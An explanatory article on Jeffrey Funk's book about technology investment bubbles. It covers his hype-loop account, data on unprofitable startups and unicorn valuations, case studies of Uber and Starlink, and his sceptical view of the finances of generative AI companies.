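# Jeffrey Funk's Unicorns, Hype, and Bubbles: its claims and its reception

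## The book, its author and how he thinks bubbles form

*Unicorns, Hype, and Bubbles*, by Jeffrey Funk, is a guide for people who invest in new technology or are considering it. Harriman House published the 240-page book on 22 October 2024, with the subtitle *A guide to spotting, avoiding and exploiting investment bubbles in tech*. Funk is a retired professor of technology management who worked for many years in Japan and Singapore. This is his sixth book.

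Funk argues in the book that recent technology startups lose far more money than earlier generations did. He says hype hides this, but an investor who studies the economics can still tell a bubble from real growth. He summarized his reasons in *Why Are Start-Ups Losing So Much Money?*, in the Winter 2024 issue of *American Affairs*, and referred readers to the book for details. He argues in the article that many startups pursued businesses that needed little new technology. Ride hailing uses the same cars, drivers and roads as taxis, with software in place of the dispatcher, so it has no great cost advantage to profit from. Other startups did have a new technology, but their founders assumed that it would improve and spread quickly, and gave too little thought to who would buy it first.

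Funk opens the book with an introduction called "Understanding the real signals of future market growth". Part One is about bubbles, and the other three parts cover the "hype and economics" of startups, of technology, and of science-based technologies, which grow out of basic research, as lasers and semiconductors did. The publisher's synopsis lists cryptocurrencies, the metaverse, self-driving vehicles, delivery drones and solid-state batteries among the bubbles. But according to the synopsis, ignoring new technologies can be even worse than betting on them, because the investor may miss the next real advance.

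### Funk's career

Funk has worked for about 45 years as an engineer, consultant and professor, according to Harriman House's author page, *Jeffrey Funk*. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1984 with a dissertation on the economics of robots. AI was then in its second wave of hype, which centered on expert systems. These programs follow hand-written rules and were supposed to make robots much cheaper to program. Funk describes this period in *The State of Innovation and the Impact of AI* (2024), a Mind Matters News interview partly released in April 2023 as Mind Matters News episode 233. He admits that he thought robots were going to take over the world and expected many of the things that excite people today to arrive by 1990, because his professors had told him so.

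His next big forecast went better. Funk, who held posts at Hitotsubashi and Kobe universities, was living in Japan around 2000, when the country had the first successful mobile internet services. He told Americans that they would want them too. Some replied that the Japanese went online by phone only because they lacked good internet access on computers. In a 2004 talk he argued that the future lay in apps, and after the iPhone few people would have disagreed. He also won the NTT DoCoMo Mobile Science Award, named after a Japanese phone operator.

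Funk turned pessimistic while teaching at the National University of Singapore. For seven years he taught a course there on the economics of new technologies, from superconductors to quantum computing. When he updated the slides each year, he noticed that many of the technologies had made little progress since the last version. He told Mind Matters News that he grew steadily gloomier from about 2012 onwards.

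He says he changed his view because of the evidence, by which he means a sustained trend of improvement in a technology. He had been hopeful about phones because of Moore's Law, the long-running trend of computer chips doubling in power about every two years, which gave phones enough memory to hold apps. He could find no such trend for most of the technologies that excited investors in the 2010s. He made an exception for quantum computing because the number of qubits, its basic units, kept rising, but he still thought useful products were decades away.

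Funk is now a consultant and a fellow of the Discovery Institute, the American think tank that produces Mind Matters News. He has written more than 50 academic papers, but much of his audience is on LinkedIn, where he posts daily and has more than 54,000 followers.

### The terms he uses

A startup is a young company that aims to grow fast, usually on money from outside investors, before it earns a profit. Much of this money is venture capital, which specialised funds collect from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy individuals and invest in return for shares. The investors cash in when a bigger company buys the startup, or when the startup first sells shares on a stock exchange in an initial public offering (IPO).

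A unicorn is a privately held startup valued at $1 billion or more. The word caught on in 2013, after the investor Aileen Lee pointed out how many such companies there were. *The Crisis of Venture Capital* (2021), also published in *American Affairs*, cites a count of 233 in the United States and 227 in China by June 2020. Funk often still calls companies unicorns after they go public. Public companies have to publish their accounts, and he uses these to find a company's cumulative losses, which are everything it has lost since its founding, less any profits.

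Productivity is output per unit of input, such as labour, energy or land. Funk thinks lasting profit comes from productivity. A company that gives customers more than its rivals do, at lower cost, can charge a decent price and still make a profit.

Hype means claims about a technology or a company that run ahead of the evidence. A bubble is a rise in prices and investment that the later earnings of the companies or the technology cannot justify. A bubble can form around a technology that works, as happened with radio. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, give the example of the Radio Corporation of America, the leading radio company of the 1920s. Its share price rose from $43 in January 1926 to a peak of $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932, by which time people who had bought in 1929 had lost nearly everything. Allowing for dividends, the price did not return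 to its 1929 level until the 1960s, when the company was making most of its money from television.

### A loop that feeds on rising prices

Funk set out his account of how bubbles form five years before the book. In *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, an article in the Fall 2019 issue of *Issues in Science and Technology*, Funk borrowed the mechanism from the economist Robert Shiller, a Nobel laureate, and Shiller's *Irrational Exuberance* (2000). The title phrase comes from Alan Greenspan, who used it in 1996 as head of the US central bank. Shiller was writing about shares and houses. The loop goes like this:

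1. The price of some group of shares goes up.
2. People take the rise as evidence that it will continue.
3. The media, with help from the financial industry, offer sensible-sounding reasons for the rise and work them into a story about the future.
4. The story brings in more buyers, who push the price up again, and everything starts over from the second step.

The loop does not depend on profits, so it can run for years without them. Sceptics cannot easily stop it either. Funk quotes Shiller's remark that the contagion of opinion makes joining in "almost rational", which is why well-informed investors struggle to profit by betting against a bubble. Eventually prices fall and the same steps run in reverse, which Funk calls "negative hype". The fall looks like evidence, a gloomy story forms around it, and people sell.

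His example is the dot-com boom. As the shares of internet companies rose in the late 1990s, many people came to believe they would keep rising indefinitely. The media described a new economy in which online businesses would reorganise whole industries and earn enormous profits. Goldfarb and Kirsch illustrate the strength of this belief with eToys, an online toy shop. In February 2000, the year the bubble burst, the company was worth $7.7 billion, 35 per cent more than Toys "R" Us, the leading chain of physical toy shops. Its chief executive, Toby Lenk, was proud of the losses: "We're losing money fast on purpose, to build our brand".

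Private startups have no daily share price, but in Funk's account funding rounds play the same role. Observers judged a startup's success by the money it had raised instead of its profits or how happy its customers were, and its valuation mostly reflected that money. A large investment could therefore be used to justify the next one.

The story also changed, and Funk dates the new one to Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and later bestsellers that predicted rapid change, great prosperity and perhaps mass unemployment. In 2019 he thought the resulting bubble was already "in full bloom" around smartphones, Big Data, AI, blockchain, driverless vehicles and robotics. By the time of the 2025 podcast *Jeffrey Lee Funk on Unicorns, Hype, and Bubbles*, from New Books in Economic and Business History, the discussion had moved on to generative AI, which produces text, images, video or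 code on request.

Much of the 2019 article describes who keeps such stories going. Consultants want clients to believe that their skills and strategies go out of date every few years, and Funk says there are five times as many consultants as in 1970. University press offices imply that a laboratory result is nearly a product. Business schools sell entrepreneurship, and the number of entrepreneurship programmes grew from about 16 in 1970 to more than 2,000 in 2014. Technology websites need page views and run sponsored articles that look like ordinary news. Politics also plays a part, since libertarians like cryptocurrencies, environmentalists like electric cars, and both groups are impatient with questions about cost.

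One of Funk's examples is a forecast based on little evidence. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, extrapolated from the energy purportedly saved by DeepMind and Nest Labs, both owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to a 10 per cent cut in the energy use of the whole United Kingdom. Funk could find no other evidence of such savings. DeepMind had lost about $580 million in 2017 and Nest $569 million in 2018.

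This is mostly an argument from motive. Funk shows that many people gain by exaggerating and that their numbers have grown, but he does not measure how much money their exaggerations moved. An investor also can't use the loop to predict when the turn will come. In September 2022, in Mind Matters News' *Why People Keep Investing in Cool Companies That Lose Money*, Funk expected optimism to last until a bigger startup crash, which he put months or even years away. He thought the crash would not come until high interest rates had used up the money left over from pandemic stimulus. A technology that deserves its rising price will also go through the same four steps, so distinguishing it from a bubble requires some outside measure. This is why Funk puts so much weight on profit and productivity.

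### Why venture funds keep paying

Shiller's loop explains why the public buys, but it is less obvious why professional investors, whose job is to pick good companies, keep funding bad ones. In his Winter 2024 *American Affairs* article, Funk starts his explanation with the fees that venture funds charge their own investors. These fees are fixed, so the managers can profit even if the startups do not. For example, a firm that manages $1 billion and charges 2 per cent collects $20 million a year however its startups perform. Funk thinks this leads firms to hire people who are good at raising money and telling stories rather than spotting opportunities.

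The point is fair, but venture firms normally take a share of any profits on top of the fee, and a firm with a poor record may struggle to raise its next fund. In his 2021 *American Affairs* article, Funk accepted that a few funds earn high returns but argued that most investors cannot reliably pick them out.

Funk told Mind Matters News that the way to make money is to hype a technology company, draw in investment and take the company public. He said nobody wants to wait 30 years for the technology to improve people's lives. Early investors who sell after the IPO can profit even if the story is false, as long as others believe it until they sell.

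The next stage is pressure to grow. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters News in *Over a Cliff?* (2024), Funk and the economist Gary Smith wrote that venture capitalists had pushed troubled startups "to grow and grow some more" when they needed better ideas. Startups usually do this by charging customers less than the service costs and using investors' money to cover the difference. Funk suspects that demand for many of these services would collapse at full price. If he is right, the sales figures are misleading and help keep the loop going, because growth that investors have paid for looks like proof that customers want the product.

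Growth at this speed also crowds out experiments. In 2019 Funk suggested that ride-hailing firms could have used their data to help public transport companies plan better routes, with vehicles of different sizes. Instead, the firms raced to build the same service. Funk reports the investors' reason for this. A managing partner at SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, said that Uber had three hundred copycats within a year and that the only protection was to "get big fast". That may well be sensible for a single company, but when every company does it, they all lose money on similar designs.

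Founders respond to the same rewards. Funk cites an analysis which found that acting like an expert, even without experience, can help a founder raise venture capital. As funding rounds got larger, founders got richer and harder to remove. The pitch that suits this market has what Funk calls the "wow factor", a grand goal with no explanation of how to reach it.

Funk credits the argument about incentives to earlier critics of venture capital. He says he basically agrees with them, and adds that there are also too few breakthrough technologies to invest in, so more venture money flows to weaker ideas. Investors could fix the problems with fees and growth targets by writing better contracts, but that would not end the shortage of technologies. Because of this shortage, Funk does not blame cheap borrowing alone, though he expected higher interest rates to hurt. In 2024 he wrote that unprofitable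 startups were not just a leftover from the years of zero interest rates, and blamed decades of change in venture capital, business education and research.

### From the articles to the book

In the 2019 article, Funk already wanted managers, investors and journalists to ask several questions about any new technology. Is anyone using it, are the customers satisfied, and are the suppliers solvent? What does it offer over what it replaces, and at what cost? Are cost and performance improving? How did similar technologies fare? Where would further improvement come from? He applied some of these questions to hyperloop, a plan to send magnetically levitated passenger pods through steel tubes in a partial vacuum. Its closest relative is the magnetically levitated train, which he regards as an old and unsuccessful technology. Hyperloop adds speed, but also the expense of the tubes and the vacuum,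 so its supporters have to show that the extra speed is worth the extra cost.

In a 2021 *American Affairs* article, Funk compared recent unicorns with startups from the previous fifty years and asked why the older ones did better. His main explanation was that the older companies had semiconductors, disk drives and the early internet to work with, while the newer ones mostly had apps. He traced the problem to universities, which in his view had taken over basic research from corporate laboratories and turned it into a contest for grants and publications. He proposed tax credits and matching grants to bring some of that research back into companies.

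When Mind Matters News interviewed him, he was finishing a book on all this and had not settled on a title. An author's note at Salon, *Jeffrey Lee Funk*, mentions what was very probably the same book under the title *Big Promises, Small Results*, with a long subtitle about hype that conceals startups' losses and the slow pace of new science. The finished book covers the same ground as the articles, from bubbles and startups to science-based technologies, but Harriman House published it under a title addressed to investors, whereas the articles were aimed largely at policymakers and universities.

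## The claim that startups lose more money than they used to

Funk bases his case on four observations. Fewer technology companies are profitable when they go public than in the past. Unicorns often keep losing money for years afterwards. Their losses add up to far more than Amazon, the usual example of a startup that rewarded patient investors, lost before it became profitable. Almost no startup of the last twenty years has become one of the hundred most valuable companies. These observations cover different groups of companies, and the evidence is much better for the first than for the last.

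### Profits at the time of the IPO

Funk takes his figures from Jay Ritter, who directs a research initiative on IPOs at the University of Florida. About 80 per cent of companies were profitable when they went public in the early 1980s, but only 22 per cent in 2021. Funk calls these companies "start-ups", but Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, includes only technology companies that listed on the American stock market. He leaves out startups that failed, stayed private or sold themselves to a bigger company, and puts biotechnology in a separate category. A company counts as profitable if it made money over the twelve months before the IPO.

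The newest figures, for 2025, show no real recovery. Of 34 technology companies, 24 per cent were profitable, or 26 per cent without the three that listed their existing shares directly. Venture-backed companies, which are closer to what Funk means by startups, did slightly worse.

Percentage of companies that were profitable when they listed, from Ritter:

| Year | Technology | Venture-backed technology | Outside technology and life science | Median age, technology |
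|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 91% | 93% | 70% | 6.5 years |
| 1984 | 80% | 81% | 85% | 6.5 years |
| 1990 | 94% | 100% | 87% | 8.5 years |
| 2000 | 14% | 6% | 46% | 5 years |
| 2010 | 64% | 61% | 70% | 11 years |
| 2021 | 22% | 16% | 49% | 12 years |
| 2025 | 24% | 22% | 67% | 12 years |

In *Today's Startups Are Doing Much Worse Than Those of the Past* (Mind Matters, March 2025), Funk wrote that the percentage had "steadily declined since the 1980s". It actually collapsed in the dot-com boom, climbed back to 71 per cent in 2009 and then fell again. Companies that lose money can only go public when investors are willing to buy their shares, so the percentage was bound to be low in 2021, when technology IPOs raised a record $59 billion. But it was hardly any higher in 2024 and 2025, which were much quieter years.

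Companies also stay private longer now, so they ought to look better at the IPO. The median technology company that listed in 2021 was 12 years old and had sales of $234 million in 2024 dollars. The median one that listed in 1983 was six years old and had sales of $27 million. Funk made a similar point in 2021. A reader of the shorter version of his American Affairs article on the website Wolf Street asked how startups had been doing in 2000, and he replied that they were doing just as badly but went public at about a third of the age.

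A fall in the number of technology IPOs, from an average of about 60 a year in the 1980s to 36 a year since 2001, complicates the comparison. The percentages exaggerate the decline if plentiful private money now lets healthy companies avoid the stock market, but understate it if the missing companies are mostly weak ones. Ritter's data can't show which is true, because they only include companies that listed.

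The second-to-last column of the table shows that the share of companies outside technology and life science that were profitable at IPO also fell, from about 85 per cent in the mid-1980s to 49 per cent in 2021. Funk's explanation, a shortage of breakthrough technologies, can hardly account for that decline. The share has since recovered to 67 per cent, so the problem now looks worse in technology, but some of the long decline seems to come from investors accepting losses more readily in general.

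The results also depend heavily on the sample. Mondaq's *2026 IPO Report* found that 63 per cent of all companies were profitable in 2025, up from 28 per cent in 2017–2021, while Ritter's figure for all IPOs in 2025 is 47 per cent. Mondaq's sample evidently includes many small businesses, since the median company outside life science had revenue of only $20.6 million.

Reported earnings can mislead too. American accounting rules count most research and much software development as a cost in the year the company pays for it, but spread the cost of a factory over its working life. If two companies invest equally for the future, the one that employs programmers will report a lower profit than the one that builds factories. Ritter uses reported earnings without correcting for this, so some of the decline may reflect a shift from factories to software, but probably not all of it. Microsoft, Oracle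 and Genentech also had to charge research against their profits, and all three were profitable within eight years. The rule also doesn't explain losses that come from giving customers discounts.

Whether a company is unprofitable at its IPO only weakly predicts whether it will be a bad investment. Ritter followed the shares for three years from the first day's closing price, leaving out the IPOs of 1999 and 2000. Technology companies with sales above $100 million beat the market by 16 percentage points if they were profitable and by 11 if they weren't. Smaller ones trailed it by 13 points if profitable and by 19 if not. So a company's size mattered much more than whether it had made a profit. The recent record of venture-backed technology IPOs as a whole gives more support to Funk's pessimism. From 1999 to 2024, a period that includes the dot-com crash, their shares lost an average of 13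 per cent over three years, about 20 points worse than the market.

### Unicorns that stay unprofitable

For his 2021 article in *American Affairs*, Funk collected the accounts of 73 American unicorns that had published their results. Only six made a profit in 2019: Etsy, Zoom, Sunrun and the financial companies Square, GreenSky and Oportun. Seven of 70 made a profit in 2020, but three of the original six had dropped out by then. In 2019, 21 of the 73 lost more than 50 per cent of revenue, and another 13 lost between 30 and 50 per cent. Funk is a little careless here, since his introduction puts Uber, Lyft, Pinterest and Snapchat above 50 per cent, while his count puts them in the 30 to 50 per cent group.

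Funk found almost no relationship between a unicorn's age and its losses relative to revenue, which weakens the case that unicorns grow out of their losses. He also doesn't accept the pandemic as an excuse, because many unicorns sold things that people wanted during lockdowns, such as video calls and food delivery. Among the 59 unicorns for which he had full 2020 results, the ratio of income to revenue improved at 26, worsened at 29, and stayed about the same at four.

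On Wolf Street, Funk predicted that the profitable share might rise to 15 or 20 per cent, but not much higher without dramatic changes in technology or scale. The forecast was good, as his 2024 *American Affairs* article reported that about 85 per cent of listed unicorns lost money in 2023, which leaves about 15 per cent. But the two figures do not cover exactly the same companies, and the later article gives only the percentage.

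Funk's statements about the unicorns' ages don't quite match. In 2021 he wrote that all 73 were founded after 2003 and that 45 were more than ten years old. In 2024 he wrote that most listed unicorns were more than fifteen years old in 2023, so they would have to have been founded before about 2008. In March 2025 he wrote only that most were founded before 2012. All three statements could be true, since the groups differ and a company founded in 2007 was also founded before 2012. But the 2021 count does not establish the fifteen-year claim, because a startup founded in 2010 could be among the 45 and still have been only 13 in 2023. The safer claim that most are at least ten years old is enough for his argument.

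China is harder for Funk to explain. About 60 per cent of its unicorns were unprofitable, against 90 per cent in America, although unicorns in both countries used much the same technologies. Funk says that many Chinese unicorns came out of large established companies and faced weaker competitors in a fast-growing economy. He writes that the difference largely disappears after correcting for these factors. Even if he is right, this explanation gives more weight to competition than to the technologies available.

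### What a billion-dollar valuation means

The reported valuation that makes a startup a unicorn is often too high. The standard method multiplies the price per share that the newest investors paid by the total number of shares. This works for a company with one kind of share, but startups usually create a new kind each time they raise money, and the newest investors often get the best protection if the company does badly.

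Gornall and Strebulaev use Square, the payments company, as an example in their manuscript on venture capital valuations. In October 2014 Square raised $150 million by selling shares at $15.46 each. Its reported valuation of $6 billion came from applying that price to all 388 million of its shares and options. But the new investors, unlike the other shareholders, were guaranteed at least $18.56 worth of shares for each share they had bought if Square went public. A year later Square went public at $9 a share and had to give them extra shares to make up the difference. Gornall and Strebulaev put Square's fair value after the 2014 round at $2.2 billion.

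In their published study, *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) applied this reasoning to 135 American unicorns. They took the terms of each kind of share from legal filings and used a model to estimate its value. Reported valuations were on average 48 per cent above fair value, and for 14 companies they were more than double it. Common shares, which founders and employees usually hold, lack the special protections, and the reported price overstated their value by 56 per cent. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

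Better terms for new investors can even make a struggling company appear to gain value. SpaceX raised money in August 2008, after several failed launches, by promising the new investors twice their money back. Its reported valuation rose 36 per cent from the previous round, while its fair value according to the model fell 67 per cent. An investor who follows funding rounds would have taken the higher valuation as good news, which is the kind of signal Funk thinks feeds a bubble.

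The study's fair values depend on its model, and it examines share terms, not profits. An overvalued company may still have a good business, and SpaceX did not fail. Naked Capitalism's *After We Amplified Warnings of Wildly Overvalued Unicorns, They Crash and Burn* (2025) connects the finding with later unicorn failures, but generous share terms may only show that a company was already struggling to raise money.

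### The comparison with Amazon

Founders and investors often defend a startup's losses by pointing to Amazon, which lost about $3 billion before it turned profitable in its tenth year. Funk replied in 2024 that 23 American unicorns had already lost more than that. Five had lost more than $10 billion: Uber, WeWork, Rivian, Teladoc Health and Lyft. Uber had lost well over $30 billion.

The comparison needs an adjustment for inflation. By the conversion in Ritter's tables, a dollar from 2002 or 2003 is worth about $1.70 in 2024 money, so Amazon's losses come to about $5.1 billion. Fewer than 23 unicorns may have passed that amount, but Funk does not give the number. The five largest would pass it easily.

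Even so, the size of a loss is a crude measure. Venture funds have much more money to invest than they did in the 1990s, and a large loss may be worthwhile if it builds a large business. Amazon was different because its finances improved early. A Wolf Street reader who described himself as a retired chief financial officer went through Amazon's accounts and found that its free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and investment, was negative in four of its first five years as a public company and positive in every year after that. An investor could therefore see the improvement before Amazon reported an annual profit.

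Funk looked for similar progress among the unicorns in 2020 and found continuous improvement at only five of the 13 companies whose results had changed most that year: Zoom, Snap, Purple Innovation, Fiverr and Sprout Social. This is a fairer test than the $3 billion threshold, though a few quarters in a pandemic are limited evidence.

### Why there are so few new giants

A table in Funk's March 2025 article lists 23 companies founded from 1975 to 2004 that spent at least two years among the hundred most valuable. They include Microsoft, Apple, Home Depot, Amgen and Google. Twenty were profitable before their tenth year. The exceptions were Amazon and Qualcomm, which took ten years, and the drug company Gilead Sciences, which took 15. No company younger than Facebook, which started in 2004, had spent more than two years in the top hundred.

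Funk's comparison is skewed because he picked the older companies for their success and compared them with all of today's unicorns, including the failures. Thousands of startups from the same decades never came near the top hundred, and he does not count how many of them lost money. Home Depot's early profits are weak evidence about the typical startup of 1978. It would be fairer to compare the old winners with today's likely winners, or to compare all highly valued startups in both periods. Ritter's figures are closer to the second comparison because they include every technology IPO that meets his criteria, whether or not the company later did well.

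Tesla is missing from the table, although it was founded in 2003 and Funk himself names it in the same article as one of the giants of the stock market. In 2021 he explained that he discounts Tesla because it had less than 2 per cent of the American car market in 2019 and, by his account, made no annual profit until that year. He adds that the profit depended on tax and regulatory credits, and that Tesla avoided the costs of dealers and advertising that other carmakers bear. The table ranks companies by share price, so leaving Tesla out is inconsistent, even though these may be good reasons to doubt its share price. Adding it would only change the count from 20 of 23 to 20 of 24, but an investor who avoided every company without profits after ten years would have missed one of the largest gains of the period.

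An even bigger problem is how little time the newer startups have had. In Funk's own table, the median company took 17 years to reach the top hundred. Nvidia took 24 years, Apple 28 and Adobe 35. A startup founded in 2010 would not be 17 years old until 2027. Funk concedes that he "cannot dispute" this objection, though he still thinks there has been a slowdown. His counts of the older companies have also changed. In 2021 he wrote that 10 of them had reached the top hundred within 10 years and 16 within 15. The 2025 table, which he credits to the 2021 article, gives 4 and 10. The later figures make the older companies look slower, so it is less surprising that the newer ones have not yet reached the top hundred.

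In March 2025, Funk also counted only four companies founded since 2005 in the top 300 by stock market value: Uber, Airbnb, DoorDash and CrowdStrike. He placed Snowflake and Block in the top 500, and Roblox, Zoom, Pinterest and Carvana in the top 1,000. The list looks incomplete because it omits Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and Workday, which sells business software. Both started in 2005 and were worth more at the time than several of the companies he names, though he may have meant companies founded after 2005. The ranking also can't include private companies such as OpenAI, which matters more as companies put off their IPOs.

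Another possible explanation is that big companies now buy their future rivals. Google bought YouTube and Facebook bought Instagram, and some observers thought each would have been worth more than $150 billion on its own. Funk answers that the older giants grew through acquisitions too. Microsoft, for instance, got PowerPoint by buying Forethought in 1987. He also thinks the objection wrongly assumes that startups must compete in industries that the giants already dominate. But the explanation depends on whether more potential giants disappear this way than before, and his first answer doesn't address that. It seems quite likely that they do, since Funk himself reports that most startups now end in a sale and not an IPO.

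### Ride-hailing

Uber is Funk's main example, and the one that has changed the most since he first wrote about it. His point that it automated only the taxi dispatcher comes from Hubert Horan, who has written dozens of articles on ride-hailing and argued that its losses were to be expected. If dispatching is a small part of what a ride costs, automating it cannot make rides much cheaper, so investors have to cover the shortfall when fares are low. Growth does not solve the problem, because each additional ride needs a driver's time and a car.

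Funk adds that ride-hailing may make a city's transport worse overall. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that traffic in the center of San Francisco slowed from 17.4 miles an hour in 2010 to 13.7 in 2016. Most cities had limited the number of taxis for almost a century because of congestion. But the limits made taxis hard to find. One of Funk's readers on Wolf Street wrote that he liked Uber because he could get a ride at any time, even when taxi drivers were changing shifts. By Funk's own definition, a company can gain an advantage by giving customers more value as well as by cutting costs, but the argument about cars and drivers covers only costs.

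In 2021 Funk thought a political backlash could lead to regulations that would cause the "ultimate collapse" of companies like Uber. Instead, Uber became profitable. In 2024 he called its profits modest and attributed them to higher fares after the pandemic, when cities had cut back public transport. Americans took nearly 10 billion trips by public transport in 2019 but only 7.1 billion in 2023. Uber's average American fare rose by 50 per cent between the third quarter of 2019 and the end of 2023, much faster than prices in general. This plausibly explains how the profits began, but it also suggests that they would shrink as passengers went back to buses and trains.

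Uber's operating profit has not shrunk so far. It rose 30 per cent over the year to $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although the same quarter of 2025 was easy to beat because it included a $479 million charge for legal and regulatory matters, according to Fortune (2025). Net profit fell to $512 million from the $6.63 billion, on revenue of $13.47 billion, that AP's *Uber* (2025) reports for the third quarter of 2025. Operating profit gives a better idea of the business because it leaves out taxes and changes in the value of investments. The 2025 net profit included a one-off tax benefit of $4.9 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), and the 2026 figure included a $476 million loss on the value of Uber's stakes in other companies.

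Higher fares alone can't explain these results, since the number of trips grew by 16 per cent. Deliveries also contributed to the growth. Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*, a note for the investment research firm Morningstar, credits their strong growth but still has some concerns about rides.

Horan's argument about costs has held up better than Funk's doubts about Uber's survival. In the third quarter of 2026, Uber handled 4.1 billion trips and deliveries and made an operating profit of about 34 cents on each, out of roughly $15 that the customer paid. That is a thin profit for a company that outlasted so many competitors. Somebody buying the shares today can ignore the old losses, but the investors who funded them would have to wait more than five years for operating profit at this rate to match the $30 billion that Uber had lost by early 2024.

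## The signs of a bubble, and whether AI shows them

Losses appear in a company's accounts only after the money has been spent, so Funk also looks for warning signs in the product and the technology. The five questions below come from his articles, mainly the Winter 2024 one in *American Affairs*, and the book may group them differently.

1. Does the product raise productivity, or does it only repackage an old service?
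2. Is the technology itself improving fast?
3. Are the first customers the people who gain most from it, or does the company assume a mass market?
4. Do people measure the company's success by the money it has raised instead of its profit?
5. Does the wow factor take the place of an explanation of how the company will reach its goal?

Productivity can mean haircuts per hour in a salon, or passengers moved per unit of land in a city. Funk likes the card reader from Square, now called Block, a two-inch device that plugged into a phone and let any business take card payments. For a time Square was the most profitable unicorn. Then it moved into cryptocurrency and "buy now, pay later" credit, and by 2022 it was losing money.

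Funk thinks online courses fail the test because they are the same courses for a larger audience. Coursera, Udemy and Udacity had combined revenue of only about $1.1 billion in 2021. But reaching more students with the same hours of teaching does raise productivity by his own definition. The courses' weakness, he says, is that they lack the credentials students want, which an investor who only measured output per hour would miss.

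His example of slow improvement is the virtual reality headset. Makers have to trade a smaller headset against a wider view, and headsets still make people feel sick, as they did twenty years ago. Microsoft could not solve the problem for American soldiers, even though its army contract implied a price of $183,000 per headset.

A slowly improving technology can still earn money if the company starts with customers who will pay a lot or who need little from it. Without such customers it struggles, as delivery drones do. They cannot deliver to the balconies of high-rise flats, where most people in big cities live, and in the suburbs they have to avoid power lines.

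The fourth sign was so common that investors coined the words "decacorn" and "hectocorn" for startups valued at more than $10 billion and $100 billion. As for the wow factor, supporters of ride hailing promised the end of private cars and parking lots, and supporters of telehealth promised the end of doctors' offices. Such promises sound more plausible if startups routinely overthrow old companies. As evidence that they do, some people point out that only 52 companies from the 1955 *Fortune* 500, a list of the largest American companies, are still on it. Funk replies that the average age of companies on the list, counted from their earliest roots, rose from 63 years in 1955 to 100 in 2020.

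Funk sets no thresholds for these questions, so an investor has to decide how fast is fast enough. A company can also do well on one question and badly on another, as Starlink did.

### Starlink

In 2024 Funk listed satellite internet among the technologies of the 2010s that had hardly spread. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had just over four million subscribers, while the world had 8.9 billion mobile phone subscriptions. Funk also wrote that Starlink's speeds were "barely improving". But he praised Elon Musk for admitting that it would always be a niche service and for going after customers such as airlines.

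By the third quarter of 2026 Starlink had 13.6 million consumer subscribers, more than three times as many. Baburajan (2026), in *Starlink Subscribers Reach 13.6 Million as US Upload Speeds Jump 42%*, also reports speed tests by Ookla. In the first half of 2026 Starlink's median download speed in the United States was 120 megabits per second, up 12 per cent in a year, and its median upload speed was 21, up 42 per cent. About 40 per cent of its American users reached the official broadband benchmark, compared with 19 per cent a year earlier.

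Funk could fairly answer that download speeds fell in 16 states and that T-Mobile's home internet, which runs over its phone network, was nearly twice as fast. Cheaper plans with a speed limit may account for part of that gap. He could also point out that in May 2026 Starlink discounted a plan that had started at $50 a month to $29 in some areas for the first three months.

Funk worries about discounts that investors have to pay for, but Starlink seems to earn enough to cover its own. SpaceX's connectivity business had revenue of $5.25 billion in the third quarter, up 69 per cent, and adjusted profit of $3.5 billion, up 82 per cent, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*. The adjusted profit excludes the cost of satellites wearing out, which is probably large because the company has 11,100 in orbit. After all costs, SpaceX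 as a whole earned $4.4 billion that quarter, as Keith (2026) reported in *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%*.

Starlink is still a niche compared with mobile phones, but its slow gains in speed were a poor guide to its growth. About nine in ten of its new American customers came from cable, old telephone lines or wireless home internet, and few came from fibre. Starlink did not need the fastest connection to attract them. An investor would have judged Starlink better by asking Funk's question about the first customers than by asking his question about technical progress.

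### What Funk has said about AI

Funk was already sceptical of AI when the book came out. He discussed the book in *Money and Me*, from Your Money with Michelle Martin, a broadcast whose topics included overhyped AI and overstated claims about productivity. In his Winter 2024 article he wrote that AI was "arguably experiencing its own bubble". He argued that the many new products made progress look rapid, but AI models kept producing hallucinations, false statements presented as fact. He cited a *Nature* article by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, who found that larger language models trained to follow instructions had become less reliable.

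By March 2025 he was writing more about AI companies' finances. He reported in Mind Matters that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. It therefore spent about $8.7 billion, or $2.35 for each dollar of revenue. He thought other AI startups, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, were "in worse shape".

In *Different Bubbles, Different Methods of Detection* (Mind Matters, October 2025), Funk explained how these losses could support a much larger boom. OpenAI charged less than its services cost, which increased demand for them. It then needed more computing power from cloud companies, which needed more chips from Nvidia, so revenues and share prices rose all along the chain. One of his examples was Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. By his figures, each video cost about $5 to make and a $20 monthly subscription included 100 videos, so a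 subscriber who used the full allowance would have cost OpenAI about $500 a month.

Some of the funding was also circular. Two months later, in *The Generative AI Bubble Has Begun to Pop* (Mind Matters, December 2025), Funk quoted an investment banker's figures of $100 billion from Nvidia to OpenAI and $300 billion in agreements between OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle. Oracle buys Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's investment can return to Nvidia as sales. Funk took the falling shares of Oracle and of CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, as a sign that investors were noticing. He also wrote that OpenAI might never become profitable.

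Funk made his most definite prediction in February 2026, in *This year's Super Bowl ads*, an article with Gary Smith (Funk and Smith, 2026). It compared that year's AI advertisements with those of the dot-com companies in 2000, just before the crash. Funk and Smith argued that language models were not useful or reliable enough for customers to pay prices that covered the cost. They said that the companies selling them lost more money as they gained customers, and were more likely to go out of business than to become profitable.

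By June, in *AI and the extraordinary claims made without extraordinary evidence* (Mind Matters, 2026), he sounded less sure about the timing. The Nasdaq index had risen 20 per cent since the previous October. Some companies were cutting back on AI, and he asked whether the bubble would now pop or this was another false alarm.

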